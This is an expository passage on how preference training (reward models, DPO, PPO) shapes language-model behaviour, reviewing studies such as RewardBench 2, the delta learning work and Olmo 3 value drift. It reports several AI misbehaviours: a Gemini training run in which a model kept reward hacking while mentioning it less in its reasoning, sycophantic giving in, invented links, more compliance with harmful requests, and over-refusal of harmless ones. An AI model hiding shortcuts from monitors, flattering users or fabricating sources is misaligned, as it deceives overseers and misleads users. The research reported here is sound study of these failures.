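*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 100 reward models on 1,865 prompts. In the five domains below, each prompt has one good response and three bad ones, so guessing would score 25%. The "AI judges" are general language models prompted to compare or rate responses, much as they would be when labeling data for RLAIF.

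| System | Factuality | Precise instructions | Math | Safety | Staying on topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 8B, reward model | 84.6% | 66.3% | 77.6% | 96.7% | 98.4% |
| Allen Institute 70B, reward model | 81.3% | 41.9% | 69.9% | 88.4% | 86.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, AI judge | 75.5% | 61.9% | 89.8% | 88.1% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 4, AI judge | 82.7% | 41.9% | 74.9% | 89.5% | 86.2% |
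| Range across 21 leading systems | 67–87% | 35–66% | 62–90% | 88–97% | 81–98% |

All of these systems did worst on precise instructions, such as answering without the letter "u". A simple program can check these exactly, so verifiable-reward RL is better suited to them. Math separated the AI judges from the conventional reward models most clearly, with Gemini 2.5 Pro 12 points ahead of the best conventional model. On safety, however, several conventional reward models beat every AI judge.

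The high safety scores show that reward models can recognize a refusal, but not that they can distinguish appropriate refusals from inappropriate ones. In that domain, the good response declines the request and the three bad ones comply, so a reward model that favored refusal would score very well even if it also preferred refusing harmless requests.

Malik and colleagues also trained their own reward models to find out where these differences come from. One preference dataset helped most with safety and staying on topic, and another helped most with factuality. In math, the underlying language model mattered more than the data. Reward models built on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model beat others built on 70-billion-parameter Llama models.

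These AI judges date from the first half of 2025, and current models are far more capable. But a high score on questions with clear answers doesn't mean an AI labeler's choices will match people's preferences. In *R-Align* (2026), the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 87.9% on a version of RewardBench 2 but only 65.2% on a test of agreement with human preferences. Some of this difference comes from disagreement among people, since no labeler can agree with both of two raters who choose opposite responses.

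### Does accuracy predict which behaviors change?

If the reward model's accuracy determined how far a behavior moves, the RewardBench 2 scores would predict large changes in safety and small ones in following precise instructions. The best evidence for such a link comes from best-of-N selection. Malik and colleagues generated 16 responses to each prompt from seven benchmarks with Tülu 3 8B's SFT checkpoint, then used 113 reward models to select among them. A reward model's RewardBench 2 score correlated at 0.87 with the average quality of the responses it selected. Its math score predicted results on math and coding tasks especially well.

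Best-of-N selection uses only the order of the scores, while reinforcement learning is also affected by the size of the gaps between them. In reinforcement learning, the link between a reward model's accuracy and the trained model's performance is much weaker. Malik and colleagues used PPO to train the same checkpoint, which initially averaged 54.1 over nine tasks, with 17 reward models. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similar results, close to the 60.3 of Tülu 3's own DPO model.

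Some of the reward models with the highest benchmark scores produced much worse results. They came from a different model family than the model being trained, or had learned from data unlike the training prompts. One reason could be that their scores varied little across the trained model's own responses, which a benchmark that uses other models' responses would not reveal.

Three more studies find weak links between benchmark scores and the results of training:

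- Shang and colleagues trained four language models with 13 reward models each. They tried to improve the accuracy measure by ignoring errors on responses that scored below the model's average reward, which training would not reinforce anyway. This usually helped, but the correlation with gains in quality stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.
- *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports rank correlations with PPO results of 0.03 to 0.37 for three benchmarks of personal preferences. All the correlations are multiples of 1/35, as they would be for a ranking of only six reward models, so chance could easily explain them.
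- *R-Align* compared two AI judges with similar benchmark accuracy by using each to train Qwen3-8B. The reward rose steadily under both. The quality of the responses kept improving under one judge and collapsed under the other.

These studies mostly measure overall quality, so they can't show whether a reward model's accuracy on a particular behavior predicts how much that behavior changes. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) comes closer because it reports several outcomes separately. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model with reward models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. The trained model tended to gain reward by writing longer responses when the smallest reward model was used, but its response length was much more stable with the largest. Its accuracy on the AIME 2025 math competition was about 3% higher with the largest reward model than with the smallest, while its scores on coding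 benchmarks differed by less than 1%.

The choice of reward model therefore affected some behaviors much more than others. A weak reward model may fail to tell better reasoning from worse while still favoring longer answers, which makes writing more the easiest way to earn reward. The small effect on code is harder to interpret, because the reward models might have been equally good or equally bad at judging code, or the model being trained might have had little left to gain from this kind of training.

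### Behavior that the grader cannot detect

Reinforcement learning can make a behavior less visible without making it less common. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a case at Google that did not involve preference training. A penalty for reward hacking (taking shortcuts on tasks) accidentally applied to the reasoning that a model wrote before its answer.

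*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes details of a training run from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and did not contribute to any production model. During training, hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent, while solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before.

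The odds that a hack went unmentioned rose by a factor of 4.5. If hacks increased in line with the features of the solutions, unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled, while openly discussed hacks fell by only about a tenth. A developer who read only the reasoning would have seen an improvement even though the behavior got worse.

The formula for the optimum predicts part of this result. If a penalty applies only to shortcuts that the model mentions, honest solutions and unmentioned shortcuts both become more common by the same factor. The penalty alone should therefore have reduced total shortcuts. Since signs of hacking increased instead, something else probably encouraged hacking, such as the reward for completing the task.

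Efforts to train away sycophancy could have the same problem. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a fixed amount from the reward of any response that agrees with a user's false claim. In the notation of the shift formula, a penalty of $\beta \log(m_1/m_0)$ would exactly cancel any increase in agreement. They have not tested this in training, and the penalty requires a reliable way to detect agreement. A response can support a false belief without stating it, for example by mentioning only the facts in its favor. If the detector missed such responses, training could replace open agreement with the subtler kind.

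## What the preference pairs contrast

Reward models and DPO both learn from the difference between the two responses in a pair, so a behavior equally common in chosen and rejected responses gets almost no direct signal, however many pairs contain it.

### Behavior that both responses share

In DPO, one pair moves the model's parameters in the direction

$$\beta\,\sigma\big(-\beta\,[g(y_w)-g(y_l)]\big)\,\big[\nabla\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

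Here $\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)$ is the direction that raises the log-probability of response $y$ fastest. The factor in front weights the pair, and the bracket pushes the chosen response up and the rejected one down. If both responses open with the same greeting, the two pushes cancel exactly for those words. If both are polite in different words, the pushes on politeness cancel approximately. SFT on the chosen response has no term for the rejected one, so it would make the greeting more likely.

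A simple count shows how much contrast a dataset contains. Suppose that only one behavior affects which response wins. Let $n_+$ be the number of pairs in which only the chosen response shows it, $n_-$ the number in which only the rejected response does, and $N$ the total. The Bradley-Terry model then fits a reward gap of

$$d = \log\frac{n_+}{n_-}$$

Pairs in which both responses or neither show the behavior drop out. At the optimum, the log-odds of the behavior shift by $d/\beta$.

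Early training depends instead on a behavior's average contrast, $(n_+-n_-)/N$, which is its rate among chosen responses minus its rate among rejected ones. Every pair has the same weight at the start, so the push on a behavior is proportional to this contrast. The table uses invented counts for a dataset of 260,000 pairs.

| Behavior | Both responses | Chosen only | Rejected only | Share of pairs | Average contrast | Reward gap |
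|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm tone | 200,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 81% | 0 | 0 |
| Adding links | 2,000 | 9,000 | 1,000 | 4.6% | +3.1 points | 2.2 |
| Flattering one kind of user | 20 | 225 | 25 | 0.1% | +0.08 points | 2.2 |

Warmth appears in most of the pairs, but they don't push the model to become warmer or colder. Links and flattery have the same reward gap, so at the optimum their odds would rise by the same factor. But links have 40 times the average contrast, so a short training run could make them much more common while hardly affecting flattery.

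Li and colleagues measured a small change in toxicity, which fits this account because the average contrast on highly toxic text in their data was only 2.9 points.

### Values in ordinary and synthetic pairs

Bhatia and colleagues tested whether weak contrast explains why preference training often leaves a model's expressed values unchanged. They trained four base models (Llama 3 with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and Qwen3 with 4 and 8 billion), then asked the models 550 questions on 11 contested topics, such as abortion and immigration. GPT-4o estimated the probability that each response supported, opposed or stayed neutral on the topic. The "drift" is the change in the average probability, on a scale from 0 to 1.

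SFT changed these stances early and often strongly. Training the 3-billion-parameter Llama on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, raised neutral responses on immigration by 0.38, mostly within the first tenth of training. Training it on Alpaca, a synthetic instruction dataset, raised support by 0.15 and hardly changed neutrality. These shifts matched the stances in the datasets, where 72.3% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of the Alpaca ones were supportive. Refusals made up 62% of a sample of WildChat's neutral examples.

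The researchers then applied PPO, DPO and SimPO (simple preference optimization, a variant of DPO) to the SFT models, using about 61,000 pairs each from HH and UltraFeedback, a dataset labeled by AI. Some of the resulting drifts were not small, although the researchers describe the drifts as minimal. On UltraFeedback, SimPO raised support for climate action by 0.27 and support for immigration by 0.18. SFT on Alpaca had raised support for immigration by less.

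In most pairs from both datasets, the chosen and rejected responses took nearly the same stance. Bhatia and colleagues measured how far apart the stances were but did not check whether the remaining differences mostly leaned in one direction. If the differences did, they could have produced drifts like those under SimPO even with a low average contrast.

For a stronger test, the researchers had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct write a supporting and an opposing response to each of 9,453 prompts from the same two datasets. They labeled the supporting response as chosen in one version of the data and the opposing response as chosen in the other. The table shows how much the chosen stance gained in the 3-billion-parameter Llama after SFT on WildChat.

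| Topic | Support chosen: PPO | DPO | SimPO | Opposition chosen: PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | −0.01 | +0.84 | +0.43 | +0.01 | +0.90 | 0.00 |
| Immigration | 0.00 | +0.53 | +0.15 | +0.08 | +0.46 | +0.02 |
| Death penalty | 0.00 | +0.30 | −0.01 | +0.14 | +0.81 | −0.01 |
| Racism | 0.00 | −0.07 | +0.02 | +0.07 | +0.15 | +0.04 |
| Average of all 11 topics | 0.00 | +0.42 | +0.17 | +0.05 | +0.49 | +0.01 |

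When the preference pairs contrasted clearly, DPO could reverse or create a stance that ordinary preference data had not changed, but the effect varied a lot by topic. Bhatia and colleagues do not report the contrast for each topic, so weaker contrast in the racism pairs or the starting rates might explain the small changes on that topic.

The abortion results also show a limit of the cancellation argument, since a behavior that both responses share can change even though training doesn't push on it directly. Both responses in a pair took a side, so the data contained no contrast between taking a side and staying neutral. Yet neutral responses fell by about 0.85 under DPO with either labeling. A large enough push towards one side can cause such a drop indirectly. Suppose a model supports a position 5% of the time, opposes it 5% of the time and is neutral the other 90%. If training multiplies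 the odds of support against neutrality by 55 and divides the odds of opposition against neutrality by the same number, support rises to 75% and neutrality falls to 25%.

### How much of the difference is the algorithm?

Bhatia and colleagues attribute the three patterns to the algorithms. In their account, PPO's KL penalty holds the model near its SFT checkpoint, while DPO strengthens stances the model already favors and only partly installs the others. SimPO drops the reference model and compares the average log-probability per token, $\ell(y)=\log\pi(y\mid x)/|y|$, with a target margin $\gamma$:

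$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\ell(y_w)-\ell(y_l)]-\gamma\big)$$

They argue that SimPO largely stops changing the model once the chosen response leads by the margin.

This is hard to establish because DPO ran with a learning rate 20 times that of the other two algorithms, which could account for much of its larger effect. The margin explanation also has a problem. If the margin were limiting SimPO's drift, a larger margin should have produced more drift, but changing $\gamma$ over a wide range hardly affected the drifts.

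The account of DPO doesn't fit the full results either. The model moved by 0.90 towards opposing abortion, so it went from mostly neutral to opposing abortion in at least 90% of its responses. The paper's example of a partial shift is the 0.46 change on immigration. The text calls this a change in support, but the detailed results show a change in opposition.

PPO could also change values substantially. In a model trained on Alpaca, choosing the opposing responses raised opposition by an average of 0.36 under PPO and 0.27 under DPO. The largest change under PPO was 0.54, on economic policy. The paper reports these same figures for both Llama 3 3B and Qwen3 4B, probably because of a copying error, so it is unclear which model they describe. PPO may have changed the WildChat models less because they mostly gave neutral answers. PPO learns from the model's own responses, and few of these would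 have taken the side that the reward model favored.

The DPO loss implies that a fully trained model ends up further from its reference model when $\beta$ is smaller. The loss depends on $\beta\,[g(y_w)-g(y_l)]$, so with a smaller $\beta$ the model has to change its probabilities more to reach the same loss. Bhatia and colleagues write the opposite, that a smaller $\beta$ keeps the model closer to its reference model, and say that their experiments confirm this.

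A short run might still show the pattern they describe. The update on each pair is also multiplied by $\beta$, so a smaller $\beta$ makes the first steps smaller under plain gradient descent. Common optimizers such as Adam rescale the updates and remove most of this effect. In the paper's PPO experiments, a smaller $\beta$ allowed more drift, as the theory predicts.

### Learning from the difference between two weak responses

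If contrast provides the signal, a chosen response could improve a model that already writes better ones. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* by counting bold section headings. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct averaged 5.9 per response before training.

| Training | Headings per response afterwards |
|---|---|
| SFT on responses with 9 headings | 24.6 |
| SFT on responses with 3 headings | 4.4 |
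| SFT on responses with 2 headings | 2.9 |
| DPO, 3 headings chosen over 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings chosen over 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 headings in both responses | 6.1 |

All three DPO datasets had headings in every response. When the chosen and rejected responses had the same number of headings, the model barely changed. When the chosen response had only one more, the model learned to turn nearly every word into a heading. Those pairs taught the model to add headings but not when to stop, because no response in the data had too many.

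The same idea worked for general quality, though the gains were much smaller. Geng and colleagues removed from UltraFeedback all responses by models about as good as Llama 3.2 3B Instruct or better. SFT on the remaining chosen responses lowered the average benchmark score of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the remaining pairs raised it to 64.5. In another test, they used DPO to train the 8B model on pairs that favored its own responses over those of a 3B model from the same family. This raised its score from 63.9 to 64.3, while training with the labels reversed lowered it to 63.2 instead.

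Geng and colleagues then tried the method at full scale on Tülu 3's SFT checkpoint. The original recipe collected responses from many strong models and had GPT-4o rank them. Geng and colleagues instead paired each response from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model with one from the 1.5-billion-parameter version, and always used the larger model's response as the preferred one. The resulting model matched Tülu 3 on 11 benchmarks. The preferred responses had to meet a fairly low standard of quality, but beyond that, the quality gap between the two models mattered most.

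### Contrasts that nobody intended

When the two responses in a pair come from a larger and a smaller model, they differ in more than quality. The larger model may write longer answers, use more bold text or agree with users more often, and DPO does not separate the differences the developer wanted from the others. This is probably what happened with Blank and colleagues' Qwen3 pairs, which made a model give in to objections much more often.

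In October 2026, Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, worked out how strong such accidental signals can be. Let $p_c$ be the rate at which the model that writes the chosen responses shows some feature, and $p_r$ the rate for the model that writes the rejected ones. If the two write independently, someone who sees only this feature can guess which response won with accuracy

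$$\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,|p_c-p_r|$$

The last term contains the average contrast. If the model that writes the chosen responses uses bullet points in 80% of them, and the model that writes the rejected responses uses them in 20%, bullet points alone identify the chosen response 80% of the time. More data from the same two models doesn't help, because every batch has the same bias.

An average over the whole dataset can hide contrasts within each subject. Suppose the first model uses bullet points in 80% of its math responses and 20% of its coding responses, while the second model does the reverse. With equal numbers of math and coding prompts, the overall contrast is zero. But a language model trained on these pairs can recognize the subject and learn to use more bullet points in math and fewer in coding.

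Curci and colleagues tested whether these biases affect training by generating new responses to the prompts in an OLMo 2 preference dataset, using a single pair of models for each new dataset. Training on the original dataset, which has responses from many models judged by an AI, raised OLMo 2 1B's average score on four benchmarks by 4.8 points. Training on the new datasets lowered it by 0.14 points on average.

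During training, the single-pair models became much better at telling chosen from rejected responses without improving on the benchmarks. Length was an obvious shortcut in some datasets. Qwen3-4B's response was longer than Qwen3-0.6B's in 82% of pairs, while in the original data the chosen response was longer in 55%. The OLMo 2 pairs had no such length bias. But on grade-school math problems, a simple classifier that used only formatting separated the responses of one OLMo 2 pair fairly well and those of another pair of models perfectly.

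These results don't prove that style caused the poor scores, because no model was retrained with the style differences removed. In another test, still without a judge, the responses came from nine models so that no single model's habits always marked the chosen response. This improved the average result for three of four trained models. For Gemma 2 2B, the gain rose from 0.82 to 2.00 points but remained well below the gain from the original data, which suggests that the judge's rankings or the quality of the responses mattered too.

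Geng and colleagues' success with Tülu 3 shows that a single pair of models can work well. Whether it does probably depends on what else differs along with quality. Curci and colleagues report that the developers of Olmo 3 found that size-based pairs and judge-ranked pairs complement each other.

### Predicting the changes before training

Researchers can measure contrast before training. In June 2026, the interpretability company Goodfire published a method for measuring it across many behaviors at once. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to Dolci, the set of about 260,000 preference pairs used to train Olmo 3's instruct models.

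The researchers first trained Llama 3.1 8B on Dolci's SFT data and ran that model over both responses in every pair. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features that often match recognizable concepts, to record which features were active. They then grouped related features into clusters and compared how often each cluster appeared in chosen and rejected responses. For example, a cluster about refusing might be active mainly in rejected responses.

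They also sorted the pairs by topic, adding up the feature activity in both responses and ignoring which one was chosen, so that the preference could not affect the grouping. They could then check whether the chosen responses within a topic leaned towards a concept more than they did elsewhere in the data. This comparison matters because chosen responses that are longer overall will show more of almost every feature.

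After DPO, the differences in the data explained most of the variation in how much each cluster changed ($R^2 = 0.9$). For changes tied to a particular kind of prompt, the $R^2$ was only 0.58. Each such kind of prompt often made up only about 0.1% of the data, or some 260 pairs. The early-training formula would predict this weaker fit, since a strong preference in very few pairs adds little to the average contrast.

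The 0.9 is strong evidence that contrast predicts change, but the researchers tested the predictions on prompts from Dolci itself and used the same features to make the predictions and measure the results. The 0.9 is therefore weaker evidence that the method would predict scores on an independent test of behavior.

Several of the changes were unwelcome:

- **Harmful requests.** DPO made models more likely to comply. Some Dolci pairs had a chosen response that went along with a harmful request, often one presented as fiction, and a rejected response that declined.
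- **Invented links.** When users asked for resources on sensitive topics, the model gave many more links after DPO, and nearly all of those that the researchers checked were made up.
- **Flattery about physics.** Sycophancy hardly changed on general tests. But when a user offered pseudo-profound or nonsensical ideas about physics, the model praised the user more than it had before DPO.
- **An odd kind of fan fiction.** The model became keener to write stories in which characters relaxing in a pond pass gas and kill the fish. The chosen responses told the story, and the rejected ones politely declined.

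The change in compliance appeared in Llama 3.1 8B, in Olmo models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and in a 70-billion-parameter Llama trained on Tülu 3's preference data. These models also refused harmless requests less often, so the pairs seem to have discouraged refusal in general. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2, 2026), which made Dolci, describes the same regression and says that Goodfire traced part of it to individual pairs.

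In Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, the researchers were surprised that the sycophancy score stayed flat. The SFT model already scored high, and they found few clearly sycophantic examples in the preference data outside the physics group. But Blank and colleagues found that DPO on Olmo 3's preference data greatly increased how often a model gave in to a bare "Are you sure?". A general sycophancy score can therefore stay flat while a rare kind of flattery and a common kind of giving in both become more frequent.

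### Data share or contrast?

The share of a dataset that contains a behavior predicts the effect of SFT well but the effect of preference optimization poorly. In SFT, WildChat and Alpaca moved models toward the stances they contained. When Geng and colleagues used preference pairs in which 100% of responses had headings, the resulting number of headings ranged from 1.1 to 81.1, depending on the contrast between the chosen and rejected responses.

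The share still matters because a contrast has to occur in enough pairs, as Bhalla and colleagues' weaker predictions for rare kinds of prompt show. To learn what a preference dataset will change, a developer should count the pairs in which only one response shows the behavior, note whether that response was preferred or rejected, and repeat the count for each important kind of prompt.

Adding ten thousand safety prompts will do little for safety if both responses in each pair refuse, or if both comply with slightly different wording. It can make the model less safe if an annotator or AI judge picked the more detailed response and that response was the one that complied.

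### What repairing the data fixed

Bhalla and colleagues tried four ways to keep DPO from learning an unwanted behavior. Data filtering removes the responsible examples or words. Inoculation prompting adds an instruction during training that asks for the behavior, so that the model need not learn it as a general habit. Activation steering pushes the model's internal activity towards the behavior during training, for the same reason. Reward shaping changes the loss. If $s(y)$ measures how strongly a response shows the behavior, the loss on a pair becomes

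$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[g(y_w)-g(y_l)]+\lambda\,[s(y_w)-s(y_l)]\big)$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction. When the chosen response shows more of the unwanted behavior, the second term already accounts for part of the preference. If that term equals 3, the pair's starting weight falls from 0.50 to 0.05, and the model learns much less from it.

The researchers first checked these methods on habits they had planted. They rewrote about 5% of the data so that the chosen responses included the word "goblin", and the trained model then mentioned goblins in about half of its responses on a benchmark suite. All four methods greatly reduced this. The researchers also had to add the habits to the SFT data, because the model almost never showed some of them at the start. Planting them with DPO alone would have required a lower $\beta$ and a higher learning rate, which would have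 somewhat reduced the model's abilities.

In the real data, only reward shaping fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without also increasing refusals of harmless ones. It also kept much of DPO's improvement on general benchmarks. Inoculation prompting gave no consistent improvement. Filtering can stop a model from learning the unwanted behavior, but a larger $\lambda$ can push the model towards refusal more strongly than the original pairs did.

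Formatting was harder to control precisely. When the researchers targeted only bold text, the model often used fewer tables, emojis and dashes too. Some of their detectors seemed to respond to elaborate formatting in general. Detectors built from the sparse autoencoder were more selective but reduced the targeted formatting less.

The rarer behaviors mostly remained. The best method reduced four of them on average, including the physics flattery and the invented links, but only the reduction in links was statistically significant. Even then, the links were more common than before DPO. On general sycophancy tests, stronger reward shaping brought the model back to about its SFT level but no lower, and very strong shaping hurt its other abilities. In contrast, the researchers could easily make a model more playful, though its benchmark scores fell modestly. They suggest that reward shaping works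 when the pairs contain enough clear examples of a trait, and that the preference data had too few for sycophancy.

The fan fiction came back after the researchers filtered out the preference pairs that matched it. They found a much larger group of similar examples in the SFT data, and suspect that other preference pairs strengthened a related behavior the model had learned from those examples. Removing a contrast stops its direct effect on a behavior, but other contrasts can still affect that behavior indirectly.

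## Why training one behavior moves others

Preference training can change a behavior that none of the preference pairs target, as the return of the fan fiction suggests. This happens for two basic reasons. A model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so an update that changes one response also changes many others. And the probabilities of all possible responses to a prompt must sum to one, so a response can become more likely only because training made others less likely.

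### How an update spreads

A DPO step on one pair also changes the log-probability of any other response $y'$ to another prompt $x'$, by roughly

$$\eta\,w\;\nabla\log\pi(y'\mid x')\cdot\big[\nabla\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $w$ the weight of the pair. The dot product is large when the same parameters matter for both prompts. If a model refuses to write malware and refuses to forge a passport by means of largely the same parameters, training on the first will change the second.

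In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) split the effect of training on one input on a model's output for another into three factors: how strongly and in which direction the loss pushes the output, how similarly the model processes the two inputs, and the model's current probabilities. They demonstrate the effect in a network that reads handwritten digits. Training it on a 4 also makes it more likely to read a 9 as a 4, because the two look alike.

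Ren and Sutherland fine-tuned small Pythia and Qwen1.5 models on 5,000 preferred responses and tracked other responses to the same prompts. Paraphrases of the training response became slightly more likely at first, then less likely as the training response took up more of the probability. Random strings of words were too different from the training response to become more likely with it, and became less likely throughout. The preferred response to a different training question kept becoming more likely, even though it answered the wrong question. Ren and Sutherland suggest this is one way fine-tuning causes hallucinations.

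The data can link behaviors too. Suppose raters care only about correctness, but correct answers tend to cite more sources. Training will then make both correct answers and citations more common. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) describes this as leakage. Adding ties can help, which in this example would mean adding pairs of equally correct answers that differ in their citations and picking the winner at random.

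### Olmo 3's values move together

Sun, Conmy and Engels (2026) measured such links across 265 values in Olmo 3 7B in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?* A value here is a consideration that influences a response, such as playfulness or sensitivity about mental health. They gave a fuller account in a post, *Where Do LLM Values Come From?*

The researchers used an existing test with 43,960 queries, each an implicit choice between two values. Every query came with 14 sample responses by Claude Opus 4, ranging from strongly opposing to strongly favoring each value. A language model compared Olmo's response with these samples and rated it from 0 to 6 on each value. The value with the higher rating won, and a Bradley-Terry model turned the wins into one score per value. These scores show which values gained relative to others, but not whether Olmo expressed all of them more.

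The team tested the base model and the checkpoint after each of the four later stages: SFT on reasoning, SFT for the Instruct version, DPO, and verifiable-reward RL. Safety-related values, such as age appropriateness and responsiveness to trauma, rose during SFT, whose data included explicit safety examples. These safety values fell during DPO, while values such as luxury, goal orientation and sexual freedom rose. Safety had little priority in the final model.

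The ranking changed most in the Instruct SFT and DPO stages and barely changed in verifiable-reward RL. The researchers suggest that the last stage had little effect because it used no preference rewards. Yet in Yang and colleagues' tests, that stage made Olmo 3 much more likely to side with users' political opinions. These results can both be right, since a model that agrees with whatever a user says need not favor any value consistently.

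### One factor behind many values

Many of these changes may be a single change counted many times. For each value, Sun's team took the sample responses that most favored it and calculated what share were refusals. The response that best respects intellectual property rights, for example, may be one that declines the request. This refusal share correlated strongly with the value rankings of many of the 12 leading models in the original test. The correlation was positive for Claude models and negative for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.

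In the short paper, Sun and colleagues conclude that most of the change in Olmo 3's values during DPO came from the model becoming less likely to refuse. If so, the model learned much less than a table of 265 changes would suggest.

A second test used queries that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not refuse and sample responses that contained no refusals. Changes in value scores still correlated with the original refusal shares, though less strongly. Part of what the values share therefore seems to be a broader caution that also affects how the model answers requests it accepts. This is consistent with the model's internal activations, where much of the difference between values lay along two directions, one separating safe values from unsafe ones and the other separating emotion from logic.

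### Predicting the changes from the data

The researchers also tried to predict value changes without training a model. In their best method for DPO, they ran the SFT model on both responses in each pair, averaged the differences in its internal activations, and measured how far this average pointed along each value's direction. In the short paper, the predicted and actual changes in Olmo 3 had a rank correlation of 0.741, where 1 would mean the same order. This agrees with Goodfire's successful predictions, which also used average differences between chosen and rejected responses.

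*Where Do LLM Values Come From?* covers more models and datasets and describes its results overall as "somewhat inconclusive". Its method predicts the order of the changes but not their size, and it failed on some datasets. A method that detected only whether the data discouraged refusal would also predict many of the changes.

In one case, fine-tuning Olmo 3 on buggy code lowered some safety-related values, although the prompts were ordinary programming tasks. Predictions from the model's activations correlated moderately with these changes, while predictions from a separate text-embedding model missed them, so the activation-based predictions reflected more than the visible content of the data.

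### Two cases that contrast alone does not explain

The effect of preference training depends on more than the contrast between chosen and rejected responses. Swapping the labels reverses every change at the first step, when all pairs have the same weight, but the changes need not stay opposite as training continues. The researchers tested this on about 16,000 of Olmo 3's preference pairs. With the original labels, the values shifted modestly and in ways that were hard to predict. Swapping the labels produced larger shifts and raised values associated with refusal. The researchers conclude that making the SFT model safer was easier than reversing what it had already learned, though DPO on the full dataset did lower the safety-related values.

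In the second case, the team applied DPO to the same SFT checkpoint using HH-Harmless, the harmlessness part of Anthropic's HH data. The model became less safe, even though the chosen responses were safer than the rejected ones. The researchers attribute this to the model's own responses, which were much safer than even the chosen ones.

That explanation is incomplete, because DPO has no separate term that pulls the model towards the chosen response, and Geng and colleagues improved a model using chosen responses worse than its own. Training on HH-Harmless must somehow have moved probability from the model's safe responses to unsafe ones. DPO is known to move probability to responses outside the pair, but nobody has shown that this happened here.

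### When the chosen response becomes less likely

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the chosen and rejected responses, so the loss can fall while both responses become less likely. *Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) considers a reference model that gives the chosen response 40% of the time and the rejected one 10%. The table compares two possible results of training this model with $\beta = 0.5$.

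| | Chosen | Rejected | All other responses | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 40% | 10% | 50% | 0.69 |
| Result A | 80% | 5% | 15% | 0.41 |
| Result B | 20% | 0.1% | 79.9% | 0.13 |

Result B has the lower loss, although the model gives the chosen response half as often as before.

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) gave the name "likelihood displacement" to this fall in the probability of preferred responses. It is harmless if the probability moves to equally good responses. They call it catastrophic when the probability moves to much worse ones, such as responses with the opposite meaning.

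A simplified version of their analysis shows how that can happen. A language model scores each possible next token by comparing its internal state with a vector for that token. Suppose these vectors have one dimension, which measures disagreement, with "No" at 2 and "Never" at 3. Training the model to prefer "No" over "Never" moves the internal state by the difference between the two, $2 - 3 = -1$, which is a step towards agreement. Each token's score changes by −1 times its position on the scale.

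| Token | Position on the scale | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| No (chosen) | 2 | 80% | 12.7% |
| Never (rejected) | 3 | 10% | 0.6% |
| Yes | −2 | 10% | 86.7% |

"No" used to be 8 times as likely as "Never" and is now 22 times, so the loss has fallen. But the model now usually gives the opposite answer, which neither response contained. Real training also adjusts the token vectors, which directly favors "No", so displacement occurs only when the shift in the internal state outweighs that effect.

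Razin and colleagues produced the same effect in real models by running DPO on a single prompt with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo 1B to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. In Llama 3 8B, training the model to prefer "Yes" over "No" cut the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03. This drop was harmless because the probability moved to versions of "Yes" with different spacing or capitalization.

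### Training to refuse that reduced refusal

Razin and colleagues then tested displacement in safety training. They had two instruction-tuned models, Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B, write two responses to each unsafe prompt. They always ranked a refusal above a response that complied, and used a reward model to rank two responses of the same kind. The models already refused most of the requests, so both responses were refusals in over 70% of the pairs.

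| Model | Refusal rate before DPO | After DPO | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 80.5% | 54.8% | −1.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 74.4% | 33.4% | −1.8 |

These rates are for the training prompts, and the drops were similar on prompts the models had not trained on. No pair favored complying over refusing. Refusal fell even when the researchers trained on only the pairs with two refusals, which should have had little effect on refusal because both responses refuse. It also fell when they trained on only the pairs with two compliant responses.

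The likely cause is that the chosen and rejected responses are similar. The researchers used their theory to derive a score that is high when the model's internal states for the two responses overlap strongly. On two general preference datasets, pairs with higher scores caused larger falls in the probability of the chosen responses. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other barely predicted the size of the fall. DPO on only the 5% of safety pairs with the lowest scores increased refusal. Adding an SFT term to the loss also prevented the drop, but raised refusal less.

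HH-Harmless may be a similar case if both responses in many of its pairs engage with a harmful request. This is a guess, because Sun's team did not measure how similar the responses were.

### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland identified another way for probability to shift to the wrong responses, which they call the squeezing effect. A gradient step that lowers the log-probability of one option raises the scores of the others in proportion to their current probabilities, so the most likely option gains the most. The effect is strongest when the rejected response is already unlikely, as when a single large step pushes down an option that starts at 1%.

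| Option | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely | 60% | 69.2% |
| Second | 25% | 20.3% |
| Third | 14% | 10.2% |
| Rejected | 1% | 0.2% |

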